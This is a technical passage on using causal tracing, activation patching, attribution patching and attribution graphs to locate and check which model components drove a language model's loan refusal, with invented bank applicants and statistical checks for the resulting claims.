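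A scorecard has no hidden step to trace. When a language model reads only a fixed set of fields, the bank can still get all the evidence it needs for the notice by replacing every field and observing the effect.

Feature scores assume a table with defined fields, as Cheng and colleagues point out, and free text has none. Suppose the nurse attaches a letter explaining that she left work for two years to care for her son. If the bank deleted the sentence about leaving work and the refusal score fell, it would know that the sentence mattered, but not why. The model might have inferred that her income was unstable, that she was a woman or that she was a single parent. Colorado's draft rules would require the notice to identify such an inference if it was a principal reason.

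Rewriting the letter doesn't fully separate these possibilities. Changing "my son" to "my father" may suggest a different age and a different risk of another absence. Deleting words can also produce letters unlike anything an applicant would send, and the model may respond to the oddity. The model's stated reasons might include the employment gap but omit whatever it inferred about her sex.

Tracing could help here because it lets an analyst leave the letter unchanged and alter what the model computes from it. If she has found a direction that tracks the applicant's sex, she can change the activations along that direction and see whether the model still outputs "deny". The result would be evidence about the inference itself, provided that the direction tracks sex and little else. Shanklin and colleagues' framework can't establish that, because it covers only comparisons between inputs to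 a fixed model, so an experiment on the model's internals needs separate checks.

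## Tracing the cause of one decision inside a model

In its simplest form, causal tracing takes three runs of the model. The analyst runs one input and saves its activations, then runs a second, different input. In the third run, she uses the second input again but replaces one activation with the value saved from the first run. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the replaced activation carried part of what made the two outputs differ. She repeats the third run for each component she wants to test.

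### How the method began

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used the term "causal tracing" for experiments on how GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Meng and colleagues adapted a technique that Vig and colleagues used in 2020 to study gender bias. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". They saved the activations from this ordinary run. Next, they added random noise to the numbers representing the words "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token representations, so that the model usually failed to give the right answer. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved activation.

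They measured two effects, where P is the probability of the correct answer:

total effect = P(ordinary run) − P(noisy run)

indirect effect of an activation = P(noisy run with that activation restored) − P(noisy run)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the list of numbers at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the output of feed-forward blocks at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

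Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment but replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. For example, they changed "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Peaks were two to five times as high with noise.

Noise may disrupt the model's normal workings, because training never included such inputs. The evidence comes from GPT-2 small and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A group of attention heads that copies the right name normally places 0.58 of its attention on "Mary". After noise was added, the same heads placed 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John", a pattern they don't show on ordinary sentences.

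Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend pairs of realistic inputs. Lenders have a further reason to use them, because a trace that relies on random noise compares the refused application with one that nobody could have submitted.

### The claim and the counterfactual pair

The analyst first writes down a claim that the trace could contradict. Suppose the bank's language model refused an application from another invented applicant, a bus driver, and the template gave the share of minority residents in his neighbourhood as 62%. The analyst could claim that "the 62% figure raised the score for refusal on this application, and a few attention heads accounted for most of the effect". "The model took the neighbourhood into account" would be too vague, because almost any result would fit it.

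She then builds a counterfactual pair by copying the application and changing 62% to 12%. The two figures should take up the same number of tokens. Otherwise, every token after them shifts position, and the software copies the activation for one word onto another.

Two checks reveal mistakes of this kind. First, replacing activations at tokens before the changed figure must have no effect, because the language models described here pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so those activations are identical in both runs. Second, replacing the last layer's output at the final token must fully restore the original score. If either check fails, the setup contains an error and the other results cannot be trusted.

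The trace can only find components that respond to the change made to the input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the text "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with the same words in Italian locates components that deal with the language. If the analyst replaced the name of the bus driver's neighbourhood instead of the percentage, she might also change the city and the typical house price, and the trace would not separate the effects of the three.

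Even a small difference between the paired prompts can change which components an analyst finds. In the sentences about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name-copying heads when they altered the second mention of "John", but nearly all their methods found all three when they altered the names at the start. An analyst should therefore try several alterations and report any component that appears in only one of them as a result for that alteration only.

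She also has to decide whether to change facts that depend on the neighbourhood. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, built pairs both ways for a transformer that classifies rows in a table. They flipped only the sensitive field in one set, and in the other they also had a language model adjust any fields it treated as dependent on it.

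For the bus driver, changing only the percentage tests whether the model used that figure. Changing the house value as well tests what would have happened if he had lived elsewhere, but someone has to assume what the house would be worth there. When several fields change, the analyst also can't tell which field's information a component carried. Changing only the percentage is therefore better for supporting a claim about one refusal.

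### The output measure

In this case, the analyst computes a score by subtracting the logit for "approve" from the logit for "deny". With the original neighbourhood, the score is +1.2, which makes "deny" about 3.3 times as probable as "approve". With the matched neighbourhood, it is −0.8, which makes "approve" about 2.2 times as probable as "deny". Changing the neighbourhood figure therefore lowers the score by 2.0.

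Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this kind of measure to probabilities. A component that adds 2 to a logit might raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what that probability was before, so the same contribution can look trivial in one application and decisive in another.

Measuring probabilities can also miss components that lower an answer's score. GPT-2 small has two known heads that do this to the correct name. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name's probability was already 0.03 on average before they replaced anything, so no replacement could lower it by more than that, and they failed to detect one of the two heads. They detected both when they measured logit differences.

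Recording only whether the answer changed is even worse for exploration, because many components usually contribute to an output and this measure counts only the one that happens to push it across the threshold.

A replacement that merely damages the model can also change the difference in logits. If the damage makes "deny" and "approve" equally likely, the score rises from −0.8 to 0, which looks as if the replacement had restored 40% of the original difference. The analyst should therefore look at each logit separately and check that the two words are still the model's most probable answers. If the logit for "approve" fell while the one for "deny" did not change, damage is a possible explanation.

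A measure called KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next words at once. It detects changes that the difference between two logits would miss, but also many unrelated to the loan.

### Replacing one component at a time

The analyst now runs the original application and saves the activations of every component. She runs the matched application repeatedly, inserting one saved activation each time. Zhang and Nanda express the result as a share of the difference between the two runs:

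share restored = (score with the replacement − score of the matched application) ÷ (score of the original application − score of the matched application)

When she inserts the activation of one attention head, head A, the score rises from −0.8 to +0.4. The share restored is (0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 2.0, or 60%.

| Activation copied from the original application | Deny-minus-approve score | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
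| None | −0.8 | 0% |
| Head A | +0.4 | 60% |
| Head B | +0.2 | 50% |
| Heads A and B | +0.9 | 85% |
| All components | +1.2 | 100% |

Both heads raise the score above zero, which indiscriminate damage would not do. Either one alone is enough to change the answer from "approve" to "deny", so a measure that recorded only the answer would have attributed the decision entirely to each of them.

Shares become meaningless when the two applications have almost the same score. If the difference were 0.05 instead of 2.0, a replacement that moved the score by 0.1 would "restore" 200% of it. Shares far outside 0% to 100% are therefore a warning sign. The analyst should report the scores alongside the shares so readers can see how large the difference was.

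Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts of the model, such as everything a layer passes on at one token, then moving to individual heads or neurons where the large parts show an effect. An analyst who starts with neurons may find that no single one has much effect and wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the information.

She can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the matched application into the original, and see which replacements lower the refusal score. This tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the refusal, whereas copying from the original tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give very different results. If refusal requires signals from two heads at once, restoring either one alone does nothing, but disrupting either one lowers the score. If a signal from either head is enough, restoring one brings back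 the refusal, but disrupting one does nothing. An analyst who tests only one direction can therefore miss both heads.

The next step is to rank the effects by size, whether positive or negative, so that the list includes heads that push towards approval. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that someone who finds half the components that favour an outcome and leaves out all those that oppose it may appear to have explained 100% or more. Zhang and Nanda used a cut-off of two standard deviations from the average to decide which effects were large enough to count. A reader can trust such a cut-off only if the analyst chose it before seeing the ranking.

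### Testing the components together, then on other applications

The analyst tests the highest-ranked components together as a proposed circuit. Inserting heads A and B together restored 85%, so other components account for the remaining 15%. A stricter test starts from the original application and replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the matched one. If the score stays close to +1.2, the two heads can maintain the refusal with little contribution from other components. If it drops sharply, the analyst missed something important when she tested components one at a time.

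A larger circuit will nearly always restore more of a behaviour, so the share restored means little without the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of a behaviour with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%. Lan and colleagues add that every component in a circuit should be necessary. An analyst can check this by removing components one at a time and seeing whether the circuit still works as well.

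Everything so far concerns one application. To find out whether heads A and B play the same part in other refusals, the analyst has to repeat the trace over many pairs. Meng and colleagues used 1,000 statements, and Zhang and Nanda used 500 for the sentences about names. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete samples and reporting the cases that failed. For a lender, this means drawing refused files at random, because an analyst could easily choose ten in which head A happens to stand out.

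The analyst should also run each pair in both directions, because models score some words higher regardless of context. In one example from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a fixed bias toward "John" accounted for about a third of the score difference, and it cancelled out when the two names swapped roles. A model might have a similar bias toward "deny".

Averages can hide differences between applications. If head A restores 60% on average, it may restore 60% in every file, or it may restore 120% in half of them and nothing in the rest, in which case the average doesn't describe any applicant. The bus driver's own trace is the only direct evidence about his refusal, and comparing it with the other files shows whether it was typical.

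### Why the shares do not add up

Head A restored 60% on its own and head B restored 50%, a total of 110%, but together they restored only 85%. An overlap like this has two common explanations.

Head B may be in a later layer and take part of its input from head A. Inserting A's activation then also changes B's output, so A's 60% and B's 50% both include the effect that A has through B. Alternatively, the two heads may supply the same information to a later component that responds only up to a certain point. Once A has supplied most of what that component responds to, B can add little.

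Copying in the opposite direction can help to tell these two cases apart. Suppose the remaining components act independently. If B passes on part of A's effect and the effects add, disrupting A in the original application should remove the same 60% and lower the score to 0. If the two heads duplicate each other, B partly makes up for A when A is disrupted, and the loss should be nearer 35%, leaving a score of +0.5.

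Real models do compensate in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables another head and then take over its work. One study found that backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Disabling an important head can therefore make it look only about a third as important as it is.

Components can also have a larger effect together than separately. When Zhang and Nanda restored three, five or ten adjacent feed-forward blocks at once, the joint effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the blocks' separate effects. Meng and colleagues had restored several adjacent layers at once, so their peaks reflect the combined effect of a group of layers, and possibly no single layer in the group is important.

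If someone insists on shares that add up, the analyst can average each head's contribution over the possible orders of insertion, as B-Shap does with the factors in a credit application. Head A adds 60% when inserted first and 35% when inserted second, an average of 47.5%. Head B adds 50% when first and 25% when second, an average of 37.5%. The averages add up to 85%, but they come from a convention for dividing the overlap between the heads, and the bank could not find them in the model.

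### Why the shares are not reasons for refusal

Copying the ranking into an adverse action notice would be a mistake, even with adjusted shares. A notice has to name facts about the applicant, and the bus driver could not learn any from "Head A, 60%" because a head is a part of the model.

The percentages also describe only the effect of changing one figure. His income, debts and credit history are the same in both applications, so they cannot appear in the trace, however much they contributed to the refusal. If lowering his debts would change the score by 5.0, compared with 2.0 for the neighbourhood, debt would matter more, but the table would not show this. To find out, the analyst would need another counterfactual pair. Head A might well carry 60% of the debt's effect too.

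Before anyone replaced an activation, the bank also knew that the neighbourhood figure mattered, because the scores of the two complete applications differed by 2.0. The only new information from the trace was where in the model the effect arose.

### Following the paths between components

Replacing head A's activation affects every later component that uses its output. In path patching, the analyst limits the change to one of those components. She gives head B the output that head A produced for the original application, while all other components receive A's output for the matched application.

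Suppose that sending A's saved output only to head B raises the score from −0.8 to −0.3, which restores 25%, and that sending it only to the final output, directly, restores 35%. Together, the two routes account for A's full 60%. The effects of A and B overlap because B's 50% includes the 25% that comes from A, so the combined total is 60 + 50 − 25 = 85%.

Without this step, two different arrangements can look the same. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast a case where head A affects the output only through head B with one where head A affects it directly and head B strengthens or weakens the signal. A developer who wants to remove the neighbourhood's influence needs to know which arrangement the model has, because blocking head B would be enough in the first but might leave most of the effect in the second.

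Simple replacement also misses components. When Zhang and Nanda replaced heads one at a time in GPT-2 small after altering the second name, they found at most one of the three name-copying heads that earlier researchers had identified. They concluded that finding the whole circuit requires path patching and extensive manual inspection.

Tracing every path is difficult because there are so many. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each has 1,024 heads and about half a million pairs of heads in different layers, so testing each pair separately would take about half a million runs for one application.

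### Attribution patching, a faster estimate

Nanda proposed a way to estimate all the replacements at once. The software runs each of the two applications once. It then makes a backward pass, a calculation that works back from the score and finds how fast the score would change if each number in each activation changed slightly. These rates are the gradient. The estimate assumes that the rate stays the same for the whole replacement:

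estimated effect = gradient · (saved activation − current activation)

Suppose, for simplicity, that head A's output is a single number, 1.0 for the matched application and 3.0 for the original. If the score rises by 0.75 for each unit, the estimated effect is 0.75 × 2.0, or 1.5. The real replacement raised the score by only 1.2, because the effect levelled off as the output rose. Using the estimate, the analyst would report that head A restores 75%, when it actually restores 60%.

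*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, applies the same estimate to the connections between components, so two runs and one backward pass can screen half a million of them. This found circuits more successfully than existing automated methods did.

Nanda recommended using the technique to find candidates, then checking them with real replacements. The estimates were fairly accurate for small parts, such as the output of one head, but poor for large ones, such as everything a layer passes on. Nanda was more concerned about missed components than about false alarms. If an estimate is too high, checking will reveal the error, but nobody checks a component ranked near the bottom. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components, and modified the method to reduce both.

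### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with real replacements in five families of models. They write the true effect as:

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation does. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the replacement. Earlier corrections accounted only for the component itself. When Zhang and Wang tried a correction based on a neuron's own curvature, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

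Their correction adds the second term. One more backward pass gives the product needed, so the software doesn't have to write out H, which would be enormous. For head A, suppose the second derivative is −0.12. The correction is then ½ × (−0.12) × 2.0² = −0.24, which lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 1.26, close to the true 1.2.

When δ is large, a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang divide the replacement into several smaller steps and correct each one. In theory, the maximum remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps. The table gives their average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

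| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction nearly removes the error in some cases and hardly changes it in others. This may partly be because Zhang and Wang built the pairs differently, swapping names in the first task but replacing a word with a random one when they tested facts. Changing 62% to 12% in a loan template is more like swapping a name. But nobody can infer the error for a lending model from these tasks, so a bank would have to measure it on its own model and applications.

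Such an error can push an important head far down a ranking. In GPT-2 small, an attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect of all 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated its effect at less than a quarter of the true value and ranked it 27th, so an analyst who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction raised it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score, and they flag estimates that score above 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. The score is therefore useful for deciding which estimates to check, but it can't confirm that an estimate is accurate.

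Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead carry out real replacements for a small sample of components, measure how far off the estimates were, and adjust the other estimates to match. This works because errors on one input tend to go in the same direction. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates.

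Corrections learned from earlier inputs help much more with averages over many inputs than with a single input, because a component's error tends to recur. On a task about recalling facts, they reduced the error in those averages by 75% to 79%. A bank studying thousands of refusals would therefore benefit more than one explaining a single refusal. For a single refusal, it is sensible to use estimates to list candidates generously, then carry out the real replacement for every component the report will name.

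### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and neurons are convenient units to trace because they already exist in the model, but one head may do many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, instead traces effects between learned features. A feature is a pattern that a second, specially trained network extracts from the model's activations. Many features correspond to concepts people can recognise.

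They build the graph in several stages:

1. They train the second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks using only a few active features at a time.
2. They put it in place of those blocks, which gives a replacement model. For their largest version on a small test model, its most probable next word matched the original's in half of a sample of cases.
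3. For the one input under study, they add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also hold fixed where each attention head looks. The output then matches the original exactly.
4. They calculate the effect of each feature on every later one as its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. These effects add up exactly, unlike the shares for heads A and B.
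5. They remove the features and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth as many features and other nodes, and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters.

An attribution graph does not require a counterfactual pair, which could be valuable in lending. An analyst using causal tracing has to think of a possible inference before she can test whether a language model made it from an applicant's letter. In an attribution graph, she might notice an active feature for single parents that leads to "deny", although the letter never mentions being a single parent. She would then have a specific claim to test.

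However, the graph has serious gaps as evidence about a decision. People have to interpret and name the features. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to it. If the neighbourhood figure affected the refusal by directing attention to the bus driver's debts, the graph would not show this.

The correction terms also hide part of the model's computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that they are specific to one input, so the adjusted model behaves like the original only on that input. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 for the best of four designs, which means that about 62% of the influence on the output ran from the input entirely through features. The other 38% or so passed through error nodes.

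Ameisen and colleagues stress that the replacement model may work differently from the original. They therefore altered features in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph. The effects generally agreed, with some deviations. An analyst who uses a graph as evidence has to repeat this check for the features she relies on.

Training the transcoder also takes a lot of compute. *ADAG* (2026) avoids this training by building graphs from the model's own neurons. Anthropic has released open tools for making graphs and has used them on the small models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

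### Cost and model size

The number of runs depends on how finely the analyst divides the model. These figures are for one application of 300 tokens and a model with 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads, the size of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Experiment | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Behavioural test on the counterfactual pair | 2 |
| Replace each layer's output at the last token | 34 |
| Replace each head across all tokens | 1,026 |
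| Replace each head at each token separately | 307,202 |
| Attribution patching for all of these | 2, plus 1 backward pass |

If a run takes a tenth of a second, replacing each head across all tokens takes less than two minutes, and replacing each head at each token takes about eight and a half hours. The analyst can shorten the token-by-token search by skipping the tokens before the changed figure. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so replacing each one at each token of a 100-token text would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimated that attribution patching would be 30,000 times faster, because it needs only two runs and a backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two more runs.

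Zhang and Wang's correction still takes little computing time. On Pythia-410M, it increased the time per input from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. A more traditional correction, which recalculates the gradient at ten points for each head separately, would have taken about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task with Llama-3.1-8B.

Tracing one decision is therefore rarely too expensive to compute, though repeating a detailed trace over thousands of applications can be. Preparing good pairs and interpreting the results will often take longer than running the traces.

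Researchers have published traces of models much larger than GPT-2. Zhang and Nanda studied models of up to 6 billion parameters in 2023, and they cite a circuit analysis published that year of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion. Zhang and Wang tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues went up to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion. Anthropic has applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size it has not disclosed.

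## Checking whether a trace proves what is claimed for it

Suppose the analyst claims, in a report to the bank, that the 62% figure for minority residents raised the bus driver's refusal score, and that attention heads A and B carried most of the effect. The scores of the two complete applications, +1.2 and −0.8, already support the first claim, but the claim about the heads needs separate checks. The reviewer should run those checks on the model version, template and settings that produced the refusal.

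In the table, the circuit is heads A and B, the original is the bus driver's application, and the matched application is the copy with 12%. The thresholds are conventions, so the analyst should commit to them before she sees any results.

| Check | Calculation | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | (score of the original with everything outside the circuit replaced − matched score) ÷ (original score − matched score) | At least the share fixed in advance, and better than 96 of 100 random circuits of the same size |
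| Necessity | (original score − score of the original with only the circuit replaced) ÷ (original score − matched score) | The same |
| Minimality | Change in the score when one component leaves the circuit | Larger than the change from removing irrelevant components, at least 90% of the time |
| Other alterations and samples | Components in both circuits ÷ components in either | 0.8 or more |
| Other output measures | Effect on the logits, on the probabilities and on the answer | Same direction on each, or an explanation of the difference |
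| Unseen applications | Number of new, randomly drawn applications that fail | None out of 59 |
| Null baseline | (1 + null runs with an effect at least as large) ÷ (1 + all null runs) | 0.05 or less |

### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Suppose the reviewer tests sufficiency by replacing everything outside the circuit, and the score falls to +0.7. The circuit has kept (0.7 + 0.8) ÷ 2.0, or 75%, of the difference. The analyst got 85% when she inserted the two heads into the matched application, but in that test the rest of the model could still respond to them. To test necessity, the reviewer replaces only heads A and B. If the score falls to −0.2, the replacement has removed (1.2 + 0.2) ÷ 2.0, or 70%, of the difference.

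These percentages mean little until the reviewer knows what an arbitrary set of components would achieve. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares a proposed circuit with random ones. To conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that the circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits, the reviewer needs it to beat at least 96 out of 100. A threshold of 95 would be too low, because a circuit that beats exactly 90% of random circuits would beat 95 or more out of 100 about 6% of the time by luck.

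The minimality test checks whether each connection in the circuit is necessary. It adds a random route through the model to the circuit, which presumably contributes nothing to the task, and measures how much the score changes when a piece of that route is removed. Removing a necessary connection should change the score by more than this at least 90% of the time, and the test classes a connection as unnecessary if the data contradict this. When testing many connections, it divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, because more tests produce more false alarms.

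Shi and colleagues also propose two strict tests. Under equivalence, the circuit alone should do the task as well as the full model, so each should outscore the other about equally often:

|P(circuit outscores the full model) − ½| < 0.1

The independence test requires that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests unless there is enough data to show a fault, so passing is easy when the sample is small. With ten applications, a circuit could score below the full model on eight and still pass the equivalence test.

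Shi and colleagues ran these three tests on six circuits from earlier research. Two came from models built by compiling a known program into the weights, and both passed all three. The other four came from trained models. One passed independence and minimality, another passed only minimality, and the remaining two, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three. One of the two that failed is the circuit for choosing between John and Mary, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

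Even so, both failed circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A reviewer who insisted on the strict tests would reject some of the best-known results in the field. A reviewer could more reasonably require the comparison with random circuits and have the analyst report how the circuit did on the other tests. For example, a reader would want to know that about half the connections in the year circuit were dispensable.

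A necessity result is weak evidence on its own. For the same two circuits, replacing activations throughout the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit, so damage does not simply measure importance. Replacing them throughout the model no longer did less damage when Shi and colleagues set the activations to zero instead of copying them from a similar sentence.

### Other inputs, samples and measures

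The analyst changed 62% to 12%. The reviewer should repeat the search with other figures, such as 5% and 30%, and with the template reworded, then measure how much the resulting circuits overlap. The Jaccard index measures this by dividing the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 components each that share 15 score 15/25, or 0.6, and they would have to share 18 to exceed 0.8. The index is too coarse for a circuit of two heads, so the reviewer can instead check that both heads stay at the top of the ranking.

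In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tentatively propose the 0.8 threshold for the average overlap across at least 100 resamples. For each resample, the analyst draws input pairs at random from her original set, allowing repeats, and runs the whole search again.

Many published methods would fall short. Across three small language models and three simple language tasks, the average overlap was 0.56 between resamples, 0.79 with newly generated examples and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Part of the gap may come from resampling itself, because a resample leaves out about 37% of the original pairs on average and so contains fewer distinct examples.

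The choice of settings had an even larger effect. On the year task, two versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Both were about equally accurate, each giving a different answer from the full model on roughly a fifth of the inputs.

Some of the variation is in the model itself. The searches used variants of attribution patching, which add estimation errors, but when Méloux and colleagues made exact replacements on GPT-2 small, a connection's effect still varied from one input to the next, with a standard deviation often close to half the average. Their index counts every connection equally, so circuits with low overlap may still share a stable core of important connections.

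The reviewer should compare several output measures for the same replacement. An effect on the logits that never changes the model's answer may be real, but it did not decide any application. If an effect appears in the probabilities but not in the logit difference, the replacement may have disturbed the model in a way unrelated to the loan.

If the analyst claims that heads A and B play this part in refusals generally, the reviewer should test them on new refused applications drawn at random, leaving out any that the analyst used to find the heads or set the thresholds. If the heads pass on all 59 applications in a sample, the reviewer can be 95% confident that they pass in at least 95% of such refusals, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The calculation is not valid if the analyst used the same 59 applications to choose the heads.

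### Comparison with a model that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result from BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. The untrained network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews appeared to track whether a review was favourable.

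An analyst who tests 1,024 heads at the 5% level should expect about 51 to look important by chance. To guard against this, the reviewer can repeat the whole search on randomised copies of the model and record the largest effect of any head in each run. Using the largest effect accounts for the number of heads tested. If none of 20 such null runs produces an effect as large as head A's, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 runs.

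The type of randomisation determines what the comparison can show. A fully randomised model will give almost the same score to the two inputs that the original model scored at 62% and 12%. Calculating the share of that difference restored would then mean dividing by almost zero, so the reviewer should compare changes in the score itself. If she randomises only the layer containing head A, she can test whether what that layer learned matters. She can also leave the model alone and change something that should be irrelevant, such as the application's reference number. If heads A and B respond as strongly to that change as to a change of neighbourhood, they aren't specific to the neighbourhood.

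*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several of these baselines need at most one run of the model and no retraining. An analyst therefore can't justify omitting them by saying they take too much computation.

### What a successful trace still assumes

A trace can pass every check in the table without showing that the analyst has found the mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind claims from activation patching. Applied to the bus driver, they are:

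- heads A and B include every route by which the neighbourhood figure affected the score;
- replacing their activations doesn't open a route that the model normally leaves unused;
- the deny-minus-approve score measures what the claim is about.

The checks provide evidence about these assumptions but can't establish them. A 75% share kept contradicts the assumption that every route was included, so the analyst can claim only that the heads carried most of the effect. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. They borrow this practice from econometrics, where researchers have long had to explain why their data support a causal conclusion.

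An audit of ten interpretability papers found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its claims, although six discussed them in part. Five of the ten treated success on some measure as proof of a causal claim. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section.

The larger audit is weaker evidence than it looks because its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract can't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how fully each disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu's audit used the main text of its ten papers, but one person did all the coding and the papers weren't a random sample. The audits show that the omission occurs in prominent work, but not how common it is. This hardly matters to a reviewer, who can ask for the list of assumptions in any case.

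### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if all three assumptions held, another circuit might fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this by trying every possible sub-network of a small network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that reproduced the function perfectly. The neurons in each could be interpreted as steps in a logical calculation in about 536 different ways, on average.

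They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, but only up to four functions.

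These networks are far smaller than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large models. They argue that anyone who believes it disappears there should show that it does. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't solve the problem in their experiments, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

A reviewer can look for a rival explanation by running the search with heads A and B excluded. If heads C and D then pass the same tests, at least two sets of components could account for the refusal, and the analyst should report both. Further interventions, such as disrupting A and B while leaving C and D intact, may help tell the two explanations apart. If either pair can maintain the refusal without the other, there is no single answer to which pair caused it.

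### An effect through an unused route

Sometimes the replacement itself creates the effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network that copies a number x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and combines them:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third value carries x to the output. The first varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). The analyst replaces only the part of the activation that lies along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, using the corresponding part from a run where the input was 5. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

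The output is exactly what she would expect if that direction carried x. But the replacement worked by setting h₂ to 2, a value no ordinary input gives it. The difference in h₁, which the network ignores, made h₂ active.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, in sentences where the model has to choose between John and Mary. They used an automated search for a direction in one feed-forward block that would make the model favour the wrong name. Earlier research had found that this block contributes little to the task. The results were:

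| What they replaced | Reduction in the correct name's lead |
|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| The block's whole activation | −8% |

Replacing the whole activation, which includes the direction, slightly increased the correct name's lead. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part that can't affect the output by itself. The block compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no influence on its output. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

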